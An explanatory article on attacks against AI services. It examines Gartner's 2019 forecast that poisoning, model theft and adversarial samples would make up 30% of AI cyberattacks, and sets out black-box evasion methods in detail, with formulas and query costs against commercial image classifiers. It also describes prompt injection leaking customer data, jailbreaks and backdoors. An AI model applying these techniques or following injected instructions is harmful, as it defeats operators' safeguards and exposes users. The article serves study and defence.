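# Adversarial Inputs and Data Poisoning Against AI Services: How the Attacks Work and How Common They Are

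## What does it mean to attack an AI model offered as a service?

An AI service (AI-as-a-service) is a machine-learning model that a provider runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. A customer's program sends the model an input and receives an output through an application programming interface (API). The customer normally has no access to the model's inner workings.

An attacker can send a model offered as a service an adversarial input, which is designed to make a trained model give an output its operator does not want. An attacker can also use data poisoning, which means planting or altering data that the provider will train a model on, so that the model learns something the attacker chose. In 2019 the research firm Gartner forecast that these two techniques and model theft would make up 30% of "AI cyberattacks" through 2022.

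### Who holds what

Two imaginary services will serve as examples. The first is an image-moderation classifier. A discussion forum sends it every picture its members upload, and it assigns each one to a category such as "acceptable" or "violent". The forum publishes the acceptable pictures and blocks the rest. The second is a language-model assistant that a shop uses for its help desk. When a shopper types a question, the shop's program puts the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of it, adds a page or two from the returns policy, and sends the whole text to the provider's model, which writes the reply.

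In both cases the provider holds the training data, the logs of past queries and the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's outputs. The forum and the shop control their own applications, meaning the system prompt, the documents and the rules for handling outputs. The attacker may have no more than an ordinary customer's API account, a forum membership that reveals only whether an uploaded picture appears, or a web page that the assistant will read at some point.

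*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, distinguishes developers, operators, users and attackers. One person can hold two of these roles. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warned Microsoft's engineers that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access to an API, and they acknowledged a grey area between proper and improper use by a paying customer. Checking passwords therefore does not keep attackers out, because an attacker may have a valid one.

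### What the API gives away

For an input picture *x*, a typical classifier computes a probability *p*(*k* | *x*) for each category *k*, and these probabilities add up to 1. The label is the category with the highest probability. Some APIs return all the probabilities, often called confidence scores, and others return only the label.

An attacker can learn more from scores than from labels alone. Suppose the classifier gives a picture a 62% probability of being violent, and a slight change to the pixels lowers this to 60%. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped and can try more like it, while one who sees only the labels gets "violent" both times and learns almost nothing.

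Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting in the Dark*, worked from this outside position with a commercial image service run by the company Clarifai. They could send it a picture and get back probabilities, but they knew nothing else about the model. Their aim was harmless, to make such models more accurate on pictures unlike those in the training data. Searching for helpful changes to the pictures through repeated queries cost over $100, while a method that ran mostly on a small model of their own reached a comparable result for about 40 cents. An attacker has the same reason to prepare on a surrogate model, one the attacker owns and uses as a stand-in for the target.

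Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs return these probabilities, usually as logarithms. Some also let the customer adjust how random the choice of token is, or make particular tokens more likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats both the detail of the output and this degree of control as ways in which attackers' access can differ. A provider can make some attacks harder by withholding the probabilities or limiting the number of queries, but honest customers lose the same features.

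### Where an outsider can reach in

A large language model is trained in several stages before it is deployed to answer queries. In pretraining, the provider trains it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the provider uses example answers and human ratings to make the model helpful and to have it refuse certain requests. A customer may then pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. An image classifier is usually trained more simply, with one round on labelled pictures and perhaps later rounds on new ones.

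| Stage | What an outsider can do | NIST's name for the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Publish or alter web pages that the provider collects | Training data control |
| Post-training | Contribute example answers or ratings | Training data control |
| Customer fine-tuning | Slip material into a customer's dataset, or become a customer and upload one | Training data control; model control |
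| Deployment: direct input | Send queries, or upload a doctored picture to the forum | Query access; testing data control |
| Deployment: retrieved documents and memory | Edit a web page or send an email that the assistant will read | Resource control |

Attackers can poison pretraining data because there is too much of it for any staff to read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens of training text to make the best use of the computing power. Post-training data is far smaller, but providers may deliberately gather it from many people, any of whom could be hostile.

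Retraining the classifier on what users send in creates a similar vulnerability. Marshall and colleagues give the example of attackers who submit antivirus software to a malware detector as if it were malware, so that the detector learns to block it. Forum members could do much the same by reporting a rival's harmless pictures as violent, if the classifier's owner trains on such reports.

Fine-tuning is an exception because the provider lets an outsider change the model's weights without seeing them. An attacker can use a public fine-tuning API to remove the refusals that post-training added. The altered copy normally serves only the account that ordered it, so an attacker who wants to reach another customer's users has to get material into that customer's dataset.

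The model's weights stay fixed in deployment, and the attacker works through what the model reads. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation: a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Some also keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions and add those to the input in later ones. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks a retrieved returns policy as data and the system prompt as instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. An attack can do more harm when the application is an agent, a program that lets the model take actions such as browsing, running code or sending email.

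How long the damage lasts depends on which stage is attacked. Something learned in pretraining can affect every customer of the model until the provider retrains or replaces it, while a doctored document works only as long as it remains in the collection. Researchers sometimes call adding such a document "poisoning" the collection, which can mislead because no training takes place. NIST's taxonomy classifies such attacks as prompt injection.

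### The basic terms

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They separate predictive systems, such as the forum's classifier, from generative ones, such as the shop's assistant. An attacker's goal can be to make the service slow or useless (an availability breakdown), to make it give outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or to extract something confidential (a privacy compromise). For generative systems, they add a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker wants the model to do something its owner has restricted.

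Their glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. For the forum, this would be a violent picture whose pixels have been changed, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it acceptable. The literature also calls this an evasion attack. "Adversarial input" is a broader term that covers hostile text written from scratch as well as slightly altered pictures, files and sentences.

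Data poisoning can lower a model's overall accuracy, change its output for a few inputs chosen by the attacker, or plant a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known case in which a model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the backdoor. The attacker usually has to act twice, first to poison the training data and later to put the trigger in the input. With a language model, the second step may be unnecessary if the trigger is a word that ordinary users type anyway.

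Model theft, or model extraction, means copying a model's parameters or abilities by querying it and learning from its answers. NIST's glossary defines it as extracting details of the model's architecture or parameters, and the taxonomy classifies it as a privacy attack. Marshall and colleagues instead describe an attacker who uses legitimate queries to recreate a model's functionality. Their description is at least as important for AI services, since a competitor who wants a cheap substitute has little reason to care whether the weights match.

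A prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. In the direct form, the user types the instructions, for instance to override the shop's system prompt. In the indirect form, a third party hides them in a web page, document or email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider trained it to refuse. The categories overlap because a hidden instruction may use a jailbreak's wording. The user's role helps distinguish them, since the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

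Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it. For Vassilev and colleagues, this includes the training data and, in the strictest version, the defences, but other researchers require only the architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case.

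Attackers of AI services nearly always start with only black-box access. Secrecy protects the provider less than one might expect, because some adversarial inputs transfer from one model to another. An attacker can develop inputs using white-box access to a model whose weights are public, then try them on a closed model.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended output. This rate means little unless the reader knows how attempts were counted. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts for each of 100 forbidden requests, and exactly one prompt works for 60 of the requests while none works for the other 40. The success rate is 60% if the tester counts requests, but 6% if the tester counts prompts. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are routinely impossible to compare because papers use different assumptions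 and methods.

The 2025 edition is the latest final version of the taxonomy. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks against agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft uses "SI systems", short for "Super Intelligence", where earlier NIST documents use "AI systems".

### Three things called "AI cyberattacks"

All the attacks described so far target a model by exploiting how it learns from data or responds to inputs. The phrase "AI cyberattack" has at least two other common meanings. NIST's preliminary draft of guidelines called the Cyber AI Profile treats the security of AI systems and the defence against AI-enabled attacks as separate but overlapping areas of work.

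In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses the model as a tool against someone else. For example, a fraudster who has an assistant write convincing emails to a company's accounts department is attacking the company, not the assistant. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 showed AI increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face.

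The other meaning covers ordinary intrusions into the computers and software around a model. Smith and Ingram describe a late 2022 attack involving PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public software index under the same name as one of PyTorch's own components, and the standard installer installed the public copy instead. The package then collected usernames, system files and other data from the machines it reached. The attack targeted AI developers but did not depend on how models learn. NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity.

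This last boundary is not entirely firm. Smith and Ingram point out that an intruder may have the same goals as someone who crafts adversarial inputs, such as making the model less accurate or triggering many false alarms. They think an attacker who already has access to the computers will often find a conventional cyberattack on the AI component more practical than the mathematical attacks in the academic literature, which may fail under real conditions.

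Some cases belong under two headings. Marshall and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on oil futures data from a trusted website. An intruder uses SQL injection to change the figures on the website, and the company's model learns from them. This is both an ordinary intrusion into the website and data poisoning of the model. A criminal who jailbreaks an assistant to obtain malware has also attacked a model and then used it as a tool. Incident counts can be broader still. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covered harms from malfunction and unintended actions as well as deliberate attacks. A share such as Gartner's 30% is hard to interpret without knowing which of these were counted.

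## What exactly was forecast, and where did the 30% come from?

Gartner presented the forecast in October 2019, at a conference in Orlando, Florida, as part of its annual list of ten technology trends. The tenth trend was "AI security". Teena Maddox, a journalist who covered the session, quoted David Cearley, a Gartner vice president, as expecting that by 2022 "30% of all cyberattacks will leverage things like training data poisoning", theft of AI models or adversarial samples.

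Gartner's written version has one more word. *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), an e-book that Cearley edited, forecasts that the same techniques will make up 30% of "all AI cyberattacks" through 2022. The e-book has a 2020 copyright date, but when Microsoft quoted the sentence in October 2020, it gave the publication date as October 2019. The two wordings therefore probably date from the same month, and the simplest explanation is that Cearley dropped a word while speaking, or Maddox did while taking notes.

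### A number without a published method

Gartner does not appear to have published a method for the 30% figure. Its press release of 21 October 2019 (Gartner, 2019) covers AI security in one paragraph, omits the figure, and refers clients to a longer report. CIO New Zealand's *From ‘practical blockchain’ to ‘shadow AI’* summarises a report on the trends by Cearley and five colleagues, but includes neither the figure nor a method. The e-book gives the forecast in a single sentence, with no survey, count of past attacks or definition of an AI cyberattack. There is also no estimate of the share in 2019, so readers cannot tell whether Gartner expected these techniques to become more or less common.

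The 30% was most likely a judgement by analysts, because the same round number appears in four predictions and separate calculations would be unlikely to produce it each time. The e-book makes one prediction for each of its ten trends, and three of them use 30%. Besides the one about AI cyberattacks, it predicts that 30% of IT organisations would extend their policies on personal devices to cover employees' physical or cognitive "enhancements", and that robots would assist over 30% of warehouse workers. CIO New Zealand quotes a fourth prediction, that for 30% of organisations the biggest risk in using AI for decisions would come from tools that untrained employees had built for themselves.

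Gartner states in a standard notice on its publications that they are opinions and should not be taken as statements of fact. An informed opinion can still be useful, but without the reasoning behind it, nobody outside the firm can check the 30% or adjust it when circumstances change.

### Thirty percent of what?

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000,000 cyberattacks in some period, and 10,000 involve AI in any way. Cearley's spoken wording implies that 300,000 attacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples, while the e-book's wording implies that 3,000 would.

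The larger number is impossible in this example, because any attack that poisons a model's training data or feeds it an adversarial sample involves AI, and only 10,000 attacks do. For the spoken version to come true, at least 30% of all cyberattacks worldwide would have had to involve AI by 2022. In August 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that only 17% of cyberattacks and data leaks would involve generative AI by 2027. The comparison is rough, because generative AI is only one kind of AI and the prediction also counts data leaks. Even so, it is hard to believe that Gartner meant 30% of all cyberattacks.

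The term "AI cyberattack" can mean only an attack on an AI system, or it can also include AI-enabled attacks, in which AI is only the criminal's tool. Raza used the narrower meaning in *AI Cyberattacks & How They Work, Explained*, a post on the blog of the software company BMC, and treated the three techniques as common types of such attack.

The e-book supports the broad reading. Its page on AI security covers three subjects: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and attackers' use of AI. A box on the same page uses a scam email, supposedly from the victim's mother, to show how machine learning can help a fraudster imitate someone's style. The forecast ends with "to attack AI-powered systems", which would be redundant if "AI cyberattack" already meant an attack on an AI system. Cearley's remark in Orlando came right after the observation that both attackers and defenders were using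 AI. CIO New Zealand's summary of the trend focuses on attackers who had only just begun to use machine learning.

None of this defines the phrase, which is vague enough that Raza, too, opens with criminals who use AI to find loopholes in company networks. But if the broad reading is right, Gartner was guessing that three techniques for attacking models would account for 30% of the attacks that involved AI. Much of the rest would be criminals using AI against other targets.

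To see how the choice affects the numbers, suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 attacks use AI as a tool against someone else and 4,000 target an AI system.

| What the 30% is a share of | Number of attacks | 30% of them |
|---|---:|---:|
| All cyberattacks | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Attacks that involve AI as tool or target | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Attacks on AI systems only | 4,000 | 1,200 |

The two readings of the e-book differ by less than the two wordings do, but they imply different shares for the three techniques among attacks on AI systems. Under the broad reading, the techniques make up 3,000 of the 4,000 attacks, or 75%. Under the narrow reading, they make up 30%, and most attacks use something else, such as stolen passwords.

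The broad share can also change while the threat to AI services stays the same. Suppose the 3,000 attacks continue at the same rate, but fraudsters start using AI-written emails and attacks that use AI as a tool rise from 6,000 to 60,000. The total rises to 64,000 and the share falls from 30% to 4.7%. The forecast would then fail only because criminals found AI useful for fraud. A provider who wants to know how often attackers will target its models needs the count, but Gartner forecast only the share.

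### How the figure spread

In a post in October 2020, Microsoft announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against machine-learning systems. Microsoft built it with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and they modelled it on ATT&CK, a catalogue that security analysts already used for ordinary intrusions. The post quotes Gartner's sentence accurately, including the word "AI" and the end date.

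Microsoft changed how the figure was used by putting it next to a statement that attacks on commercial machine-learning systems had increased notably over four years. It gave no numbers for that increase, but called the two together "compelling reasons" to secure such systems. This placement makes the forecast look like evidence of a trend already under way. Microsoft and MITRE had vetted the matrix's entries as effective against systems in real use, which shows that the attacks can work, but not how often anyone tries them.

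Other writers then took the figure from Microsoft. G5 Cyber Security's *New Framework Released to Protect Machine Learning Systems From Adversarial Attacks*, a repost of a news item from the same month, credits "a Gartner report cited by Microsoft". *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?* (Dash, 2023), a post for AIShield, a Bosch business that sells protection for AI systems, names only Gartner as the source. But Dash's quotation has a comma before "or adversarial samples" that is in Microsoft's version and not in the e-book, and the next item in the post's list is a finding from Microsoft's own survey of 28 organisations. Dash also left off the opening words, "Through 2022", so the forecast seemed to be about the future, although its period had ended eight months before the post appeared in August 2023.

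The word "AI" is also missing from the forecast as reported in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (Hiter, 2021), an article in the trade magazine *CIO Insight*. In June 2021, Hiter wrote that Gartner expected 30% of all cyberattacks to involve "data poisoning or some other adversarial attack vector" by 2022. The mistake may go back to Cearley's spoken version. Hiter also wrote that only a small handful of adversarial attacks on machine learning had succeeded in the real world, which is good reason to doubt the claim. When the magazine updated the page in February 2023, it still presented the 2022 figure as a prediction.

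VentureBeat later restored the "AI" but gave no date. Its article, which cites documents from 2024, states that thirty percent of all AI cyberattacks "will leverage" the three techniques. That statement directly follows results from a Gartner survey of security incidents, so a reader could easily mistake it for another result of the survey.

### What it would take to score the forecast

Scoring the forecast would require a fixed definition of an AI cyberattack, a representative record of such attacks up to the end of 2022, and enough detail about each to identify the techniques the attacker used. The record would have to include unreported attacks, and victims notice some kinds of attack far more readily than others.

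Even with a perfect record of attacks, the percentage would depend on how they were counted. Imagine that one person uploads 500 pictures to the discussion forum from the previous section, altered to get past its classifier, while a fraudster sends 100,000 emails written by a language model. If each picture and each email counts as an attack, adversarial samples make up 0.5% of the total. If each campaign counts as one attack, they make up 50%. Gartner did not publish a counting rule, and its 30% forecast would be far too high under the first rule and too low under the second.

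Many attacks also mix techniques. According to Microsoft's post, attackers combine adversarial machine learning with older methods such as phishing, and they may steal a model to prepare adversarial inputs against it. Gartner's verb "leverage" suggests that such an attack counts if it uses any of the three techniques, but classifying each attack by its main technique would give a lower share. The period is also ambiguous. "Through 2022" could mean all attacks from 2019 to 2022 combined, and "by 2022" could mean the share in the final year.

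Neither Gartner nor anyone else appears to have published an assessment of whether the 30% forecast came true. In May 2026 Gartner held a webinar, Gartner's *Top Cybersecurity Predictions* (2026), that promised to review which of its past predictions had come true, but the public description names none of them. An independent website, *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?*, rates how the firm's yearly trends turned out. Its 2020 entry on AI security omits the 30% and covers only the general idea that AI would help defenders and also create new ways to attack. Gartner's later surveys cannot test the forecast, because Gartner (2025) asked what proportion of organisations had experienced an attack, while the forecast concerns a proportion of attacks.

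The forecast has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted. Settling it now would require Gartner to explain what it meant and someone to find suitable records from those years.

### Gartner's later predictions

Gartner has continued to publish percentage forecasts about AI and security, each for a different quantity. VikingCloud's *Gartner’s Top Strategic Predictions for 2025 and Beyond* (2024) reports that the firm expects 25% of enterprise breaches to result from abuse of AI agents by 2028. In February 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of AI data breaches would come from misuse of generative AI across national borders by 2027. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of companies' incident-response effort would go to incidents involving custom-built AI applications by 2028, and advised security leaders to plan on that basis. Because the quantities differ, these forecasts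 cannot be added up or checked against one another, and none of them updates the 30% forecast.

Some of the predictions concern internal misuse of AI rather than attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* reproduces a prediction that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will result from breaches of a company's own policies, such as employees sharing too much information, and not from malicious attacks.

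Gartner now tends to distinguish attacks that use AI from attacks on AI, whereas the phrase "AI cyberattacks" covered both. For example, Gartner (2025) made a separate prediction in March 2025 about attackers' use of AI, which was that AI agents would halve the time needed to exploit exposed accounts by 2027.

Gartner (2026) made the clearest of the newer predictions in April 2026. It expected 25% of companies' generative AI applications to suffer at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025, and 15% to suffer at least one major incident a year in 2029, up from 3% in 2025. Unlike the 2019 forecast, these predictions have a countable unit (an application), a threshold and a starting level. However, the announcement does not define "minor" or "major" or explain where the 9% and 3% come from. The incidents also include leaks caused by ordinary mistakes, not just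 attacks.

The techniques have changed as well. The 2019 forecast lists poisoning, model theft and adversarial samples, all of which researchers had studied on classifiers. In June 2026 Gartner (2026) ranked the compromise of AI applications among four critical threats and identified custom-built agents and third-party integrations as new places to attack. Attackers can reach such applications through prompt injection, so anyone scoring the 2019 forecast would have to decide whether a prompt injection counts as an "adversarial sample". It is an adversarial input, but an analyst in 2019 was probably thinking of doctored images and files.

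The prediction that most resembles the 30% also centres on prompt injection. In August 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2029 more than half of successful cyberattacks on AI agents would exploit "access control weaknesses and prompt injections". An access-control weakness lets a person or program reach things it doesn't need. For example, if the shop's assistant has permission to open every customer's order history, a prompt injection hidden in a document may get it to send one customer's orders to another.

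This forecast has a much clearer denominator than the 2019 one, since "successful attacks on AI agents" names the target. But it exists in at least three wordings. Palo Alto Networks' *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* reproduces a version in which the attacks exploit access-control issues through direct or indirect prompt injection, so each attack must involve both. Gartner's *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026), an announcement for an October 2026 briefing, describes prompt injection only as "a primary attack vector" for them. The August wording could mean that each attack combines the two weaknesses, or that together they account for more than half of all attacks.

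The forecast's result could depend on whether an attack must combine prompt injection with poor access control or whether either is enough. In a hypothetical set of 100 successful attacks on agents, 30 use both weaknesses, 25 use only poor access control, 10 use only prompt injection and 35 use neither. The forecast fails if an attack must combine the two, since the share is 30%, but succeeds if either is enough, since the share is then 65%. The looser version is also fairly likely to succeed because an attacker often has to reach an agent through text it reads and do the damage through permissions it holds.

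Gartner published the August prediction in a forecast of spending on products that secure AI. It expected that spending to grow by 68.7% in 2027, to almost $4.8 billion, and cited the predicted attacks as a reason for companies to buy the products. Palo Alto Networks, which sells such products, displays another version of the prediction on its website. Companies with something to sell have more reason to repeat a large percentage than to check it later, though that doesn't make the prediction wrong.

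## How can an attacker fool a classifier that can only be queried?

Making an adversarial sample is a search problem. A member of the discussion forum who wants to publish a violent picture needs a slightly altered copy that the moderation classifier labels "acceptable", and many such copies probably exist. Someone with the model's weights can usually find one within seconds, but an outsider has to search by sending queries to the classifier. Researchers have spent a decade reducing the number of queries needed.

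### The smallest change that works

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Let these values run from 0 to 1, and call the picture *x*, its correct label *y* and the classifier's label for it *F*(*x*). Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, defined the attacker's task as finding the smallest change δ that alters the label:

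minimise ‖δ‖ such that *F*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*

The size ‖δ‖ usually means either the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm). Most experiments set a limit ε and accept any change within it that makes the classifier wrong. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, no value may move by more than 5% of its range. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The forum's attacker needs a targeted attack, because moving a picture from "violent" to another banned category achieves nothing.

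The weights make this easy because they give the attacker the gradient. A classifier's loss, *L*, is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The gradient lists, for each of the 150,528 values, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Software can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method then moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

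*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

Each of these changes has almost no effect on its own. If every slope has a size of 0.001, moving one value by 0.05 raises the loss by 0.00005. Moving all 150,528 values in the right directions raises it by about 7.5, enough to reduce the correct label's probability from near certainty to less than 0.1%. Moving them in random directions typically changes the loss by only 0.02, because the rises and falls nearly cancel. An outsider therefore has to learn enough of the right directions.

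An attacker who alters a file to fool a malware detector must also make sure the file can still run and do its damage. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2016 attack by Xu and colleagues on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attack used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the most promising results, to alter a malicious PDF until the detector classified it as harmless, though it remained malicious throughout.

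### Transfer from a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the sample on a surrogate model. This can work because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. Papernot and colleagues also found that the gradients of their surrogates resembled those of their targets.

They began with a few pictures, such as ten of each handwritten digit, and had the target label them. They trained a surrogate on those labels, used its gradients to generate new pictures where its output changed fastest, and had the target label these too. Repeating this cycle gave them a surrogate with boundaries similar to the target's. When they used pictures of random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. A later section covers copying a model as an attack in its own right.

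The resulting samples fooled a model hosted by MetaMind 84% of the time, one hosted by Google 89% of the time, and one hosted by Amazon 96% of the time after 800 queries. The method worked on remote models, but the researchers had created all three through their own accounts on the companies' platforms. Ready-made commercial classifiers are trained on far more data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that training a substitute for a large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power.

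An attacker can also prepare adversarial inputs on a surrogate model trained without the target's outputs. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack algorithm. They altered the same 200 photographs with each combination and sent the resulting 36,000 images to image services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. An attack succeeded if the service no longer returned any suitable label above a confidence threshold. The average success rate was 23% against Google, 19% against Baidu, 7% against Amazon and 6% against Alibaba.

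Those averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, and one who chooses well succeeds more often. The fast gradient sign method, for example, had a success rate about 7 percentage points higher than the baseline algorithm's. Targeted attacks succeeded less often. The service's reply included the surrogate's wrong label for only 3% to 10% of the samples.

Success rates were far higher in other tests. Goodman (2020) fooled services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai more than 90% of the time with two queries per picture, in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combined 20 surrogates and fooled Google's service on 91 of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each.

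Different definitions of success probably explain part of the gap. The ensemble attack counted any change in the top label as a success, even if a photograph of a dog went from "Dog" to "Mammal", which is still correct. Mao and colleagues would have accepted "Mammal" as suitable. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which tested 60 pictures on Baidu's service, used two criteria, whether the top label was wrong and whether all of the top five were wrong.

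### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the API returns confidence scores, the attacker can measure the slopes directly. Let *f*(*x*) be the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. A violent picture that the forum's classifier rates 62% violent and 38% acceptable has a margin of 0.24. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, counts an attack as successful when the margin falls below zero.

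To find the slope for one value, the attacker raises it by a small amount *h* and sends a query, then lowers it by *h* and sends another:

slope for value *i* ≈ [*f*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)] / 2*h*

Here *e*ᵢ means that only value *i* changes. *ZOO* (2017) introduced attacks of this kind on neural networks. A full estimate for a 224 by 224 colour picture takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries, and the attacker needs a new estimate for each step. At ten queries a second, each step would take over eight hours. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, so each step would have cost at least $720.

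Attackers reduce this cost by accepting a rougher estimate. *ZOO* updated only some of the values at a time. Ilyas and colleagues changed all of them at once by adding a pattern of random noise, *u*, to the picture and then subtracting the same pattern. If the margin is lower with the noise added than with it subtracted, the pattern points roughly the right way. Averaging over *m* patterns, each weighted by its effect, gives an estimate of the whole gradient, where σ sets the strength of the noise:

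gradient ≈ (1 / 2*m*σ) · Σ [*f*(*x* + σ*u*ⱼ) − *f*(*x* − σ*u*ⱼ)] · *u*ⱼ

Each estimate used 50 queries. On a classifier running on the researchers' own computers, the attack produced a chosen wrong label for 99% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Attackers can further reduce the number of queries by searching for a coarse pattern and enlarging it, because neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) searches at 32 by 32 pixels and scales the result up. That leaves 3,072 values, so the naive two-sided method would need 6,144 queries per step. The paper's attack needs far fewer, because it trains a tiny network on the attacker's own computer to predict how changes to the pattern will affect the target's scores. For every real query, it updates the pattern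 120 times using these predictions.

The attack by Krone and colleagues fooled a standard classifier of very small images every time, with a median of 50 queries. A simpler method from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) needed 116 in the same test. It tries random changes to the image one at a time, keeps those that help fool the classifier, and takes fewer than 20 lines of code.

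### Searching along the boundary

A forum member sees only whether a picture appears, so they cannot measure slopes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presents the Boundary Attack, which does not need them. It begins with a picture that already has the wrong label, such as random noise or a photograph from the desired category, and moves it towards the original in small steps.

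At each step, the attack moves the picture sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same. If the label is still wrong, it moves the picture slightly closer to the original and checks again. It undoes any move that restores the correct label, and it adjusts the step size so that about half the sideways moves succeed. The picture gradually comes to resemble the original while staying just across the boundary. In laboratory tests, the final changes were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the gradient.

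Later methods turn the yes-or-no answers into a distance. For a direction *d*, let *g*(*d*) be how far the picture must move before its label changes:

*g*(*d*) = min { *r* > 0 : *F*(*x* + *r*·*d*) ≠ *y* }

The attacker can find *g*(*d*) by repeated halving. If a move of 1 changes the label and a move of 0.5 does not, the boundary lies between them, and the attacker tests 0.75 next. A direction with a smaller *g* is better, so the attacker can compare directions without seeing any scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that measuring one direction precisely takes about 20 queries.

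*ADBA* (2024) avoids most of those measurements by testing two directions at the same distance and keeping the one that still fools the model. It considers only directions that move every input value up or down by the same amount, and it improves them by flipping the sign of the change for whole blocks of values.

Liu and colleagues kept this approach but chose a better starting point. Their attack, DPAttack, builds its first pattern from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the picture, which requires no queries. In a test on one classifier, this pattern reached the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for *ADBA*'s starting pattern. The attack then reverses patches that follow the pattern's shapes. With an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 50 queries, it fooled the classifier on 55% of pictures, while *ADBA* fooled it on 22.5%.

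### From thousands of queries to about twenty

The early attacks on commercial image services were mostly demonstrations. Brendel and colleagues tested their attack on two Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities. Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers as "dog" with 91% confidence. They began with a photograph of a dog and blended in the skiers while keeping "dog" among Google's labels. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that making this image took about 20,000 queries.

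The current evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. They used ordinary registered accounts and randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The attacks used only the top label each service returned, and any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives results for an L∞ limit of 0.05 and uses the version of DPAttack that adapts its pattern to each picture. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

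| Service | *ADBA*: success | *ADBA*: queries | DPAttack: success | DPAttack: queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

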